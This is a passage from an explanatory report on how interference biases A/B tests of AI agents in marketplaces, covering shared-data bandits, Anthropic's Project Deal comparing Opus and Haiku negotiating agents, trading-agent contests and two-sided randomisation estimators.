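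A larger sample makes this worse, because with enough customers the test becomes almost certain to show a loss that does not exist. In a second example, with 30 listings, the treatment raises the booking probability by 0.0087, but the expected difference in the test is almost exactly zero, so no sample size would give the ordinary test a good chance of detecting the gain.

Many AI agents probably fail the condition, though nobody has tested them against it. The clearest case is a pricing agent that discounts when stock is plentiful and charges more when it is short, the kind of treatment Johari and colleagues had in mind. A bidding agent that spends freely early in the day and cuts its bids as the budget runs down would have a similar problem.

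A shopping agent is more likely to meet the condition if the new version differs only in making fewer mistakes at the checkout, since that should help no matter how much stock is left. An agent that searches more patiently is less certain to meet it, because it might pass over mediocre flats when there are many to choose from and book immediately when only a few remain. An agent that ranks products differently could raise demand for some and lower it for others, and the proofs do not cover markets with different kinds of listing.

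The model doesn't cover the faster shopping agent in the example of 100 buyers and 50 items, because that agent changes who gets to the stock first without changing how likely a buyer is to want an item. Its test showed a large gain where there was none, so a company can't assume that an agent is safe to test just because it never makes a purchase less likely.

A company can partly check the condition with its own data. Treated and control customers face the same stock at any moment, so the company can compare their booking rates when stock is plentiful and when it is scarce. If the difference changes sign, the ordinary test is unreliable. But the market may rarely be nearly full during the test, which leaves little data on booking rates when stock is scarce.

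Even for a same-direction treatment, the size of the effect matters if launching costs money. Suppose the test estimates that an agent increases revenue by 3%, but the true increase is 1.5% and running the agent costs 2% of revenue. Launching the agent would lose money even though the estimate has the right sign. Johari and colleagues accept that a company in this position needs to remove the bias.

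A team also has options besides launching and rejecting. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proposes a procedure for choosing floor prices, the lowest prices at which an advertising auction will sell a slot. The procedure replays past auctions under the new floor and ends in one of four recommendations: launch, validate, hold or redesign the policy. Replays keep the market fixed, so they miss changes in how advertisers spend their budgets. A promising replay may therefore justify running a better experiment before launching.

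### Algorithms that learn from each other

A test can also lead to the wrong decision if the old and new agents learn from a shared pool of data while it runs, even without scarce stock or substitute products. Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias and found it in a large test of a live recommender system. The treated algorithm recommended more newly published content. Control users then began to consume more new content too, because their algorithm, though otherwise unchanged, was training on data from treated users. The test randomised whole countries, so the increase was unlikely to come from treated users influencing their friends in the control group.

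*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) examines when the bias reverses the ranking of two bandit algorithms. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards are unknown. It has to explore by trying options that may turn out badly, and exploit by using the option that looks best so far.

Suppose a buying agent can order from two suppliers. One delivers well 80% of the time and the other 20%, the success rates Li and colleagues use in their simulations. A greedy agent tries each supplier once and then always uses the one with the better record. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good supplier fails on its first order and the bad one succeeds. The greedy agent then never tries the good supplier again, because the good supplier's record stays at 0% and the bad supplier's stays above it. Over 10,000 orders, this possibility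 alone reduces the number of good deliveries by about 240 on average.

A more careful agent gives extra credit to options it has tried less often, a method known as upper confidence bound. It wastes a few orders on the bad supplier, but its losses grow only logarithmically with the number of orders. Over a long run, it is clearly the better agent.

When the two agents share data, the greedy agent learns about the good supplier from the careful agent's orders. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy agent's expected losses then stay below a fixed limit however long the test lasts. The careful agent still takes losses from its own exploration, so it looks worse. If the company launches the greedy agent for everyone, no agent explores any more and the large losses return.

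The better algorithm can therefore look worse when its rival explores too little. The ranking stays correct in the cases Li and colleagues study where the rival explores too much, because excessive exploration hurts the rival's own performance whether or not it shares data. They prove this only for two standard families of algorithm. In simulations, sharing data also helped correct an algorithm's inaccurate starting assumptions, which narrowed the gap between the algorithms but did not reverse their order.

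These results assume that all users have the same preferences and that stock is unlimited. They apply most directly to agents that keep learning during the test. By inference, an agent built on a fixed language model would avoid the problem unless it draws on a shared record of past deals.

### Separating or filtering the data

If each algorithm is trained only on its own data, which is the obvious solution, a new algorithm with 5% of the traffic has only 5% of the data and may lose the comparison for that reason alone.

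Oh and colleagues at the Korean advertising company Dable propose a compromise for bidding models. An auction produces training data only if the company's bid wins, so the new model may train on advertisements it would not have chosen, in auctions it would not have won. Their filter replays each of the old model's winning auctions through the new model and drops those where the two models' outputs differ too much.

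It measures two kinds of disagreement. The first is how far down the new model ranks the advertisement that the old model chose. If that advertisement ranks third out of 30, two are above it, so the disagreement is 2/30, or about 0.07. The second is how much less the new model would have bid, as a share of the old bid. If the old model bid £1 and the new one would bid 80p, the disagreement is 0.2. A higher bid from the new model counts as no disagreement, since it would have won the auction too. The company sets a limit for each measure and keeps only the auctions below both.

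Oh and colleagues tested the filter in a simulation and on Dable's live bidding system, comparing each version with a reference model free of interference. In both, some filtered versions came closer to the reference than a model trained on all the shared data or a model trained only on its own data. The best limits varied by setting, so a company would have to find its own.

### Watching the total during a rollout

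Li and colleagues suggest a simpler check that needs no separate training data. Companies often roll out a new version in stages, to a growing share of users. If the version that looks better really is better, the average outcome across both groups should improve as that version's share grows. If it falls instead, the comparison may have the wrong sign.

The same check would work for the retailer's price cut, although Li and colleagues designed it for shared data. Average profit across both groups falls from £1,200 before the test to £1,188 at a half-and-half split and £1,178 at full rollout. This fall correctly indicates that the cut lowers profit, even though the £19 group earns more than the £20 group during the test.

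The warning can be faint or late. The retailer's average profit falls by only 1% at the halfway stage, which a small seasonal change could hide. In Li and colleagues' simulation of a greedy agent and a careful one, total losses rose sharply only when the greedy agent had about 96% of the traffic. A rollout like Kuaishou's, which went straight from 20% of advertisements to all of them, would not reveal such a problem until after the launch.

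## What happens when stronger and weaker AI agents trade in the same market?

A staged rollout changes the adoption share in one market over time, so the season and other conditions change too. With agents built on language models, a company can instead run several copies of the same market at once, keeping the people and goods the same but varying the share of the stronger agent. Anthropic did this in December 2025, in one of the first trials in which AI agents traded real goods for both buyers and sellers.

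### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. The AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, plus or minus what they had earned or spent. The agents traded on Slack, the company's chat system, taking turns at random. On its turn, an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal without human approval.

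Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Opus is therefore the treated agent and Haiku the control agent, and the adoption share is about 0.5 in Runs B and C and 1 in Runs A and D. Only Run A counted, but participants did not know this until they had completed a survey about all four runs. Agents in Run A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

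| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.63 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.217 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference.

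The estimate of 2.07 deals compares people with themselves. It comes from participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, so it does not depend on who had the most attractive things to sell. The price estimates compare sales of the same item, using the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. They come from the model

price = item effect + run effect + 2.68 × (seller has Opus) − 2.45 × (buyer has Opus)

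where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. A narrower comparison gave a somewhat larger figure. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011).

These differences are sizeable in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. In Anthropic's most striking example, which is far from typical, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. That gap is ten times the average effect.

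Most of the extra deals seem to have been purchases. Each person listed about eight items, so a gain of 6.63 percentage points in the chance of selling each one adds only about half a sale per person. That leaves about one and a half extra purchases per person. These are less clearly a benefit than sales, because an agent can buy things its owner does not need. In Run A, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

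### Did people with the weaker agent notice?

Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and warns that the same could happen in real markets.

The survey only weakly supports this. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them (61%) preferred what they got in the Opus run. With so few people, that result is compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a strong preference for Opus. It would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 people had preferred the Opus run.

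The fairness scale also ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so deals that are unfair in opposite directions can average out at 4. If one end meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, an Opus agent that overcharged as a seller and underpaid as a buyer would still look fair on average.

Telling an agent to bargain harder did not noticeably help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for those asking prices, the gain fell to about $1 and was not significant (p = 0.275). Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid $0.56 more, also not a significant difference (p = 0.778). This evidence is weaker than the evidence on models because participants chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

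### Why $24.18 against $18.63 is not the price of a weak agent

Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. This $5.55 difference doesn't necessarily mean that having the weaker agent costs a buyer that much per item.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
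| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

These deals all come from the mixed runs, since Run A alone had 186 deals between Opus agents.

Anthropic randomised which person got which model, but the agents decided what to buy and from whom, so the Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things. Suppose Opus agents sell only books at $10 and speakers at $40, and charge everyone the same. If books make up 71% of Opus buyers' purchases and 53% of Haiku buyers' purchases, the Opus buyers pay $18.70 on average and the Haiku buyers pay $24.10. The gap is $5.40, although nobody paid more than anyone else for the same thing.

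In the estimate that compares sales of the same item, buyers with Haiku paid $2.45 more than buyers with Opus, less than half of the $5.55. The table's other rows are also a reason for caution, because when the seller had Haiku, buyers with Haiku paid only $0.85 more than buyers with Opus. Opus sellers may be especially good at getting higher prices from weak buyers, or the mix of items may have differed, and the averages can't show which explanation is right.

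The same-item estimate has a milder version of this problem. It uses only completed sales, and the agent affects whether a sale happens. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimate may overstate their effect on price.

### What would happen if everyone had Opus?

The comparison between Opus and Haiku users in the mixed runs estimates the private advantage of Opus when half the users have it, not the effect of upgrading everyone. A seller who upgrades alone gets $2.68 more per item and a buyer who upgrades alone pays $2.45 less, but the other party to the deal bears the whole cost. If both upgrade, the model predicts that this will raise the price by only $0.23 (2.68 − 2.45), so the advantage almost disappears, as it does for the fast shopping agent when every buyer has one. This prediction assumes that the effects of the buyer's and seller's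 agents are additive, which is somewhat doubtful given the averages by pairing.

Better agents could increase the total number of deals by finding trades that weaker ones miss. Estimating the effect of a full rollout on deals would require comparing Runs A and D with a market of only Haiku agents, which Anthropic did not run. So it is unclear whether Haiku users made fewer deals because Opus agents took the available deals first or because Haiku agents would have made few deals anyway.

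The existing runs give a rough estimate of the advantage Opus users had while half the market used Haiku. The deals in the table add up to 364, or 182 per mixed run. All four runs had 782 deals in total, which leaves 418 for the all-Opus runs, with 186 in Run A and 232 in Run D. Each deal counts for both a buyer and a seller, so people averaged 5.3 deals in the mixed runs and 6.1 in the all-Opus runs. If the mixed runs were evenly split between the models, a gap of 2.07 deals means Opus users averaged about 6.3 and Haiku users about 4.2.

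The head start is then only 0.2 deals (6.3 − 6.1). Opus users apparently made almost as many deals when everyone had Opus as when half the market had Haiku, which may mean that better agents create some extra trade. This evidence is weak because the two all-Opus runs differed by 1.3 deals per person (5.4 in Run A and 6.7 in Run D).

Four runs were too few to establish whether the models made a difference, even if the pattern had been clearer. There are six ways to pick two runs out of four, so if the models made no difference, the two all-Opus runs would still come out as the top two one time in six, well above the usual 5% threshold. If the gap between Runs A and D is typical, Anthropic would need about 23 runs of each type for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 27 deals per run, the observed difference between the averages.

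Airbnb cannot copy Miami's rental market, but Anthropic could run more copies of an agent market without recruiting more volunteers or requiring anyone to hand over goods. It could also add markets where every agent uses Haiku, and others where a tenth or nine-tenths of the agents use Opus. Designs that vary the adoption share across separate markets use the same idea.

However, more copies would not make the participants more representative. They would still be 69 volunteers from one AI company, each with $100 to spend, trading with colleagues. The copies also could not show how people respond to their results, for example by raising their asking prices or paying for a better agent.

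### When other people's agents help

In a price negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss, but other kinds of bargaining leave more room for an agent to help the people it deals with. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 243 people in 81 groups of three.

The players traded coloured chips, and each player privately valued the colours differently. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much they increased the value of their chips.

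Each group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The Advisor recommended a move that the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate chose and made the move itself, and the player could not veto it, so only the Delegate is an AI agent in the sense of acting without approval. In every game, all three players had access to the same kind of help and decided each turn whether to use it.

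Zhu and colleagues measured each result as a share of the largest total gain the group could have made. Their baseline was 72 groups of people who played without AI in an earlier study. Those groups achieved 0.537 of the maximum, or 0.179 per player.

Access to the Delegate raised the group's score by 0.084 (p = 0.033), but the p-value rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The Advisor and the Coach raised the score by only 0.006 and 0.026, and neither result was close to significant.

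About 35% of players never used the Delegate to make a proposal. These non-users scored 0.218 on average, 0.039 (21.6%) above the baseline without the Delegate (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). Users scored 0.201. Comparing users with non-users in the same games would therefore suggest that the Delegate lowered its users' scores by 0.017, even though both groups scored above the baseline.

This is probably because the Delegate made better offers. People tended to propose cautious, even swaps of about 10 chips, while offers made with AI help were larger, at about 12 to 13 chips. The other player has to agree to a swap, so a good offer can benefit both sides, whether or not the other player uses AI. Accepted offers that people made by hand also created more value in Delegate games (3.11 per trade) than in Advisor games (2.68) or Coach games (2.75).

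The 21.6% is probably not all a spillover from other players' agents. People chose whether to use the Delegate, so the non-users may have been better bargainers to begin with. The Advisor games had almost as many accepted AI-assisted offers as the Delegate games (158 against 160), and those offers were nearly as good, yet non-users in the Advisor games scored 0.017 below the baseline. If good offers from other players were enough to help non-users, they should have helped in those games too. Zhu and colleagues conclude that selection explains at least part of the result.

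The study also defines non-users loosely, as anyone who made all their proposals by hand, including players who let the Delegate accept or decline offers for them. The players did not know when others were using AI. Zhu and colleagues suspect the benefit might vanish if they did, because people might become more defensive.

The spillover also makes it harder to estimate how much users gain. Access to the Delegate raised the average individual score by 0.028 (p = 0.067). Zhu and colleagues divide this by the 64.6% of players who used it and get a gain of 0.043 per user, which is correct only if non-users gained nothing. If non-users gained 0.039, users gained only about 0.022, the difference between their score of 0.201 and the baseline. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that 0.043 combines the effect of a player's own Delegate with the effects of other players' Delegates.

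They suggest a follow-up that randomly assigns who must delegate. For example, a researcher could require none, one, two or all three players in a group to use the Delegate. Comparing the remaining players across groups would then measure the effect on bystanders without self-selection.

### Contests in which the winner depended on the rivals

Researchers who build trading software faced the same problem more than twenty years earlier. They mostly studied the continuous double auction, which is similar to how stock exchanges work. Buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce offers at any time, and anyone can accept one. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) describes how the field's common aim became finding a "dominant strategy" that would reliably beat every other known strategy.

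In 2001, a team at IBM showed that software traders could consistently outperform people in such an auction. According to De Luca and Cliff (2011), IBM researchers soon published a newer strategy, GDX, which beat that study's two strategies in contests between agents. The researchers therefore suggested that GDX might be the best published strategy for these auctions.

The result of such a contest can depend on how many agents of each kind take part. At IBM, Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das used two kinds of test. In a one-in-many test, a single agent uses one strategy while all the others use another. In a balanced-group test, half the buyers and half the sellers use each strategy, and each agent is matched with one using the other strategy that has the same limit prices (the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept). This keeps a strategy from winning just because its agents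 got better limit prices.

Together with markets in which every agent uses the same strategy, these tests cover the range of adoption shares.

| Market | Adoption share of the new strategy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old strategy only | 0 | Y0(0) |
| One new agent among many old ones | Near 0 | Private advantage for the first adopter |
| Balanced group | 0.5 | Private advantage at half adoption |
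| One old agent among many new ones | Near 1 | Private advantage over the last holdout |
| New strategy only | 1 | Y1(1) |

Project Deal covered only half adoption and full adoption.

An example shows why one share is not enough. Suppose some traders post prices and each earn £6 a day. Others wait, never announcing a price and only accepting good ones from posters. A waiting trader earns £12 multiplied by the share of traders who post.

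A single waiting trader among many posters earns nearly £12, so waiting looks twice as good as posting. In a balanced group, both strategies earn £6. When only one trader posts, waiting earns almost nothing and posting is clearly better. If everyone waits, nobody announces a price and nobody trades, so a full rollout of waiting loses £6 per trader, even though a test in a balanced group would have found no difference between the strategies.

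Something similar happened to the reputation of Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), a strategy by Perukrishnen Vytelingum that took over as the best known. Its designers had tested it against GDX and an older strategy, both in markets where all agents used the same strategy and in mixed markets. They also modelled traders gradually switching to whichever strategy earned more, and estimated a 0.85 probability that traders would adopt AA.

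Later researchers tested AA much more widely. Cliff analysed more than 3.4 million simulated sessions in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* and found that simpler strategies routinely beat AA when supply and demand changed over time. *Fools Rush In* cites Cliff's study, along with a 2015 study by Daniel Vach and *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) by Snashall and Cliff, as evidence that AA's lead depends on the mix of strategies it competes against.

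*Use of Markov Chains to Design an Agent Bidding Strategy* (2011) systematically varied the mix of sellers in a simulated market. One seller used the strategy under test and competed with nine others of up to three types, which allows 55 mixes. The paper's own strategy, the p-strategy, still did best in most cases, but a seller's profit depended more on its rivals under some strategies than others. Every strategy tested earned more in these mixes than it had against rivals that asked only for their true costs, presumably because those rivals left little room for profit. An agent tested only against such rivals would look less profitable than it would be in a market where other sellers also add a margin.

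These are simulations of fairly simple programs, so applying them to language-model agents is an inference. But adoption shares can affect which agents do better whenever one trader's profit depends on how the others trade, as it does for Claude agents selling bikes. Opus beat Haiku in Project Deal when half the agents used Opus, but it might not when nine-tenths do, or when most of the rivals come from other companies.

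The rules for taking turns can also change the ranking. *Fools Rush In* gave simulated traders different reaction times and found further evidence against AA's dominance. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* found that the ranking changed when the traders ran in parallel. In Project Deal, Slack looped through the agents at random, so a quicker model had no advantage. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Flash in simulations but took more than 40 seconds to respond, compared with about 11 for Flash, so it was impractical in a game with 60-second turns. In a market where the first acceptable offer wins, a smaller, faster agent might therefore beat a stronger one to the best deals.

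## Does randomising both buyers and sellers remove the bias?

In Project Deal, one random draw decided which model did both the buying and the selling for a person. Most marketplaces have separate buyers and sellers, so a company can randomise the buyers, the listings or both. Randomising both doesn't remove the bias, and the simplest estimate from such a test can be worse than the estimate from an ordinary test. But the company can also learn from the test how treated and control participants compete, and use that to correct the estimate.

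### A market where flats fill up and come free again

Much of the theory uses a booking model that Johari and colleagues published in 2020. Like their model of launch decisions, it has buyers who arrive at random and booked listings that later come free, but it also describes how each buyer chooses among the free listings they consider. The probability that a buyer books listing *j* is

v_j / (ε + the sum of v over all the listings the buyer considers)

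where v_j is the appeal of listing *j* and ε is the appeal of leaving without booking, called the outside option.

If all listings are equally appealing and the market is large, the probability that a buyer books something is

s / (a + s)

where s is the share of listings that are free, and a is the appeal of leaving relative to the appeal of the platform's listings when all of them are free.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 flats, 10,000 buyers arrive each week, stays last a week on average and a is 0.5. The market settles with half the flats free. Each buyer then books with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so buyers make 5,000 bookings a week, matching the 5,000 flats that come free each week.

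The platform now builds a sales agent that answers questions about a flat and makes the flat 20% more appealing. If every buyer can use the agent on every flat, the share of free flats falls to 0.47. A buyer books with probability 0.564 / (0.5 + 0.564) = 0.53, so bookings rise to 5,300 a week. The full-rollout effect is 300 bookings a week.

### Which side to randomise

When buyers are scarce, nearly every flat is free, so one buyer's booking leaves the next buyer with almost as many flats to choose from. With s close to 1, a buyer's probability of booking is 66.7% without the agent and 70.6% with it. A test that randomises buyers measures this difference of 3.9 percentage points, because each treated buyer has the agent for every flat and each control buyer has it for none.

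A test that randomises flats does much worse. Every buyer compares flats that have the agent with flats that don't, and 37.5% of buyers book a treated flat while 31.25% book a control one. Doubling both figures to represent a whole market gives 75% and 62.5%. The measured effect is 12.5 points, more than three times the true one, because many bookings only moved from control flats to treated ones.

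When flats are scarce, by contrast, somebody books each one almost as soon as it comes free, so the agent can't add many bookings and the full-rollout effect is close to zero. A test that randomises flats gives the correct result of almost no difference, because both groups are nearly always full. A test that treats half the buyers shows a large difference, because treated buyers are 1.2 times as likely to take a flat they see and so get about 545 of every 1,000 bookings, while control buyers get 455.

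Johari and colleagues prove both results in the limit, as one side becomes extremely scarce. When flats are the scarce side, the true effect also shrinks towards zero, so the error becomes small in bookings but not necessarily as a percentage of the effect. In the balanced market with 10,000 flats and 10,000 buyers, a half-and-half test on either buyers or flats shows a gain of about 455 bookings a week, when the true gain is 300.

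A company can also change the share of participants it treats. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation*, found that moving away from an equal split between treatment and control often reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. In their simulations, choosing correctly between randomising buyers and randomising sellers mattered much more when the market was unbalanced.

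### Is the larger side worth its larger sample?

Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, show that randomising the larger side provides little extra data, although more data is the usual argument for doing so. Each booking needs one buyer and one listing, so the scarcer side limits the number of bookings however large the other side is.

Suppose there are 1,000 buyers and 100,000 flats, and 500 buyers each book a flat. If bookings were independent, the variance of the estimated effect on total bookings would be proportional to the number of bookings times the share of randomised units (buyers or flats) without a booking. This product is 500 × 0.995 = 497.5 for a test on flats and 500 × 0.5 = 250 for a test on buyers. The test on buyers therefore has about half the variance, even though its sample is a hundredth of the size.

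Bookings are not independent, because a flat booked by one buyer is unavailable to others. Johari and Murthy therefore model buyers who arrive in sequence and book the best remaining listing. They prove that as the market grows larger and more unbalanced, randomising the scarcer side removes the main part of the bias. They also prove that the variance from randomising the scarcer side is of no larger order than the variance from randomising the other side, though it can still be somewhat larger in a particular market.

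The proof assumes that each listing takes one buyer, sellers accept every buyer, and the outcome is the number of bookings. If listings are scarce, nearly all of them must get booked with or without the treatment. If buyers are scarce, their choices must not be concentrated on a few listings. The variance result also requires enough randomness in how bookings divide between the two groups. Standard models of human choice meet these conditions.

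Randomising both buyers and sellers may not remove the bias when AI agents take part. If shopping agents all favour the same few flats, as agents running on the same AI model might, randomising buyers would still leave a bias even when buyers are scarce. An agent that negotiates for a seller can also turn buyers away, which the market model rules out. Both concerns are inferences, because none of these studies tested AI agents.

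### Randomising both sides at once

Two-sided randomisation assigns buyers and listings separately, and the new version operates only when a treated buyer meets a treated listing. In the example, a buyer can use the sales agent only if both the buyer and the flat are treated. With half of each side treated, the model gives these weekly bookings:

| | Control flat | Treated flat |
|---|---|---|
| Control buyer | 1,270 | 1,211 |
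| Treated buyer | 1,211 | 1,386 |

Each cell covers a quarter of all possible pairs, so multiplying its bookings by four gives the total for a whole market that behaved like that cell.

- Treated buyers and treated flats (5,544 after scaling) are the only pairs with the agent. They book more than they would at full rollout (5,300), because they compete with buyers and flats that don't have it.
- Control buyers and treated flats (4,844) show competition between buyers. Treated buyers have already taken some of these flats.
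- Treated buyers and control flats (4,844) show competition between flats. These buyers can use the agent elsewhere, so they choose control flats less often.
- Control buyers and control flats (5,080) are the closest match to a market without the agent, but they still book slightly more than the 5,000 in such a market. Treated buyers leave more of these flats free, and control buyers book some of them.

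An ordinary test has only one kind of control, so it can't separate these effects. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of experiments, including this one, that measure spillovers by comparing different kinds of control pair. The spillover on treated buyers' bookings of control flats is 4,844 − 5,080 = −236. It is also −236 for control buyers' bookings of treated flats, because supply and demand are balanced here.

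Their estimates are unbiased if interference is local, meaning that a pair's outcome depends only on its own version, the share of sellers for which that buyer has the treatment, and the share of buyers for which that seller has it. *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) cites a model of content creators and advertisers where interference is local. It is not local in the booking model, because the treatment changes which flats are free for everyone. If it were, pairs of control buyers and control flats would make 5,000 bookings, not 5,080.

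Even under local interference, comparing pairs where both buyer and seller are treated with pairs where neither is treated measures the effect at the shares of buyers and sellers treated in the test. Masoero and colleagues note that this approximates the full-rollout effect only when nearly all buyers and sellers are treated.

### Turning four numbers into one estimate

Q11, Q10, Q01 and Q00 are the scaled bookings, where the first digit is the buyer's group and the second is the flat's (1 for treated, 0 for control). The naive estimate of Johari and colleagues is the treated pairs' bookings minus the average for the other three groups, or Q11 − (Q10 + Q01 + Q00) / 3. In the example, that is 5,544 − (5,080 + 4,844 + 4,844) / 3 = 621, more than double the true effect of 300. It is also worse than the 455 from an ordinary test, because the treated pairs gain bookings both when treated buyers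 beat control buyers to the treated flats and when treated flats draw buyers away from control flats.

Johari and colleagues also propose estimates that interpolate between the comparison of buyers (Q11 − Q01) and the comparison of flats (Q11 − Q10), then subtract a correction for competition:

β(Q11 − Q01) + (1 − β)(Q11 − Q10) − kβ(1 − β)[(Q00 − Q01) + (Q00 − Q10)]

The weight β is close to 1 when buyers are scarce and close to 0 when listings are scarce. It equals e^(−λ/τ), where λ is the rate at which buyers arrive per listing and τ is the rate at which booked listings return. Here both rates are equal, so β is 0.37. The constant k sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers try values of 1 and 2.

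In *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, Chawla and Syrgkanis suggest a simpler calculation. They add up all bookings of treated flats, whoever made them, and subtract all bookings of control flats. When half the flats are treated, they double both totals to represent a whole market.

| Estimate | Calculation | Weekly gain (true effect: 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5,544 − 4,923 | 621 |
| Interpolated, k = 1 | 700 − 110 | 590 |
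| Interpolated, k = 2 | 700 − 220 | 480 |
| Double Diagonal | 2 × (1,386 + 1,211) − 2 × (1,211 + 1,270) | 232 |

The Double Diagonal estimate is the closest, but it is too low, whereas the others are too high. Chawla and Syrgkanis prove that the naive estimate is too high and the Double Diagonal estimate too low for small positive effects when all buyers are alike, all listings are alike, buyers arrive as fast as booked listings return, and half the buyers are treated. Under those conditions the true effect lies between the two estimates, though a range from 232 to 621 isn't very informative.

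Whether the Double Diagonal or the naive estimate has the smaller bias provably depends on a, the appeal of leaving relative to that of the platform's listings. With half the listings treated, the Double Diagonal has the smaller bias when a is below about 2.34, and the naive estimate does when a is above that. This threshold falls from about 2.8 when few listings are treated to 1.3 when nearly all are.

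The model implies that 24% of buyers book at the crossover. On a platform where fewer do, the naive estimate would be better if the other conditions held. The main market that Johari and colleagues simulate is below 24%, since 20% of its buyers book without the treatment when supply and demand are balanced.

### Why the Double Diagonal comes out low

The Double Diagonal compares treated and control flats, as an ordinary test on flats does, but only some buyers can use the agent. In the model, when effects are small, the Double Diagonal's estimate is therefore the ordinary estimate multiplied by the share of buyers treated. In the example, the ordinary estimate is 455 and half the buyers are treated, which gives about 228, close to the 232 in the table.

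Halving works well when the ordinary test roughly doubles the effect. It corrects too much when the ordinary test is nearly right, which happens when leaving is so appealing that buyers rarely have to choose between two flats they like. In a simulated market of this kind, Chawla and Syrgkanis found that their estimate was 42% too low, while the ordinary test's estimate was 22% too high.

The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on the share of buyers treated. If the platform treated only a fifth of buyers, the Double Diagonal would show a gain of 94 bookings instead of 300, so a cautious company that starts with a small group of buyers could easily reject a useful agent.

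The Double Diagonal had the lowest bias in 35 of 40 simulated markets. Its median error was 20.5% of the true effect, compared with 117.1% for the naive estimate and 63.6% for the interpolated estimate with k = 2. It did worse than the naive estimate when the treatment made some listings more appealing and others less so, with an error of 44.5% compared with 34.5%.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the interpolated estimates, because the main simulations treat half of each side, while Johari and colleagues designed their estimates for treated shares that change with the market. When buyers are scarce, nearly all listings are treated, so the experiment becomes an ordinary test on buyers. When listings are scarce, it becomes a test on listings. In the balanced example, their rule treats about 82% of buyers and 68% of flats. The interpolated estimate with k = 2 is then 241, slightly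 closer to 300 than the Double Diagonal's 232 with equal halves.

In simulations with 5,000 listings, Johari and colleagues found that the estimates with the least bias had the most variance. Chawla and Syrgkanis did not study variance. *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) shows that, because randomising two sides adds variance, a common method of testing significance can give too many false positives when the hypothesis is that the average effect across the market is zero.

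### Which AI agents fit the design

Two-sided randomisation requires a treatment that a company can switch on for one buyer and one seller without changing what anyone else sees. The sales agent in the example meets this requirement because it can answer a treated buyer's questions about a treated flat and stay hidden from everyone else. A negotiating agent could meet it too if, in a market like Project Deal, the organiser used the stronger model only in negotiations where the buyer and seller are both treated, and the weaker one in all others.

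Randomising both buyers and sellers doesn't work for a pricing agent that posts one price to every buyer. If the agent cuts the price of a treated flat, no control buyer sees that flat at its old price. Showing each group a different price would solve this but raises the same legal objection as in retail price tests. Li and colleagues note that if all buyers must see the same price, only a test that randomises listings is possible.

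Shopping agents are often hard to test by randomising sellers. An agent that ranks all the flats in a city can't easily apply a new ranking to only half of them, because moving one flat up moves another down. According to Johari and colleagues, changes to ranking are better suited to a test that randomises buyers. With bidding agents, auctions also share a budget, so treatment in one auction can affect another.

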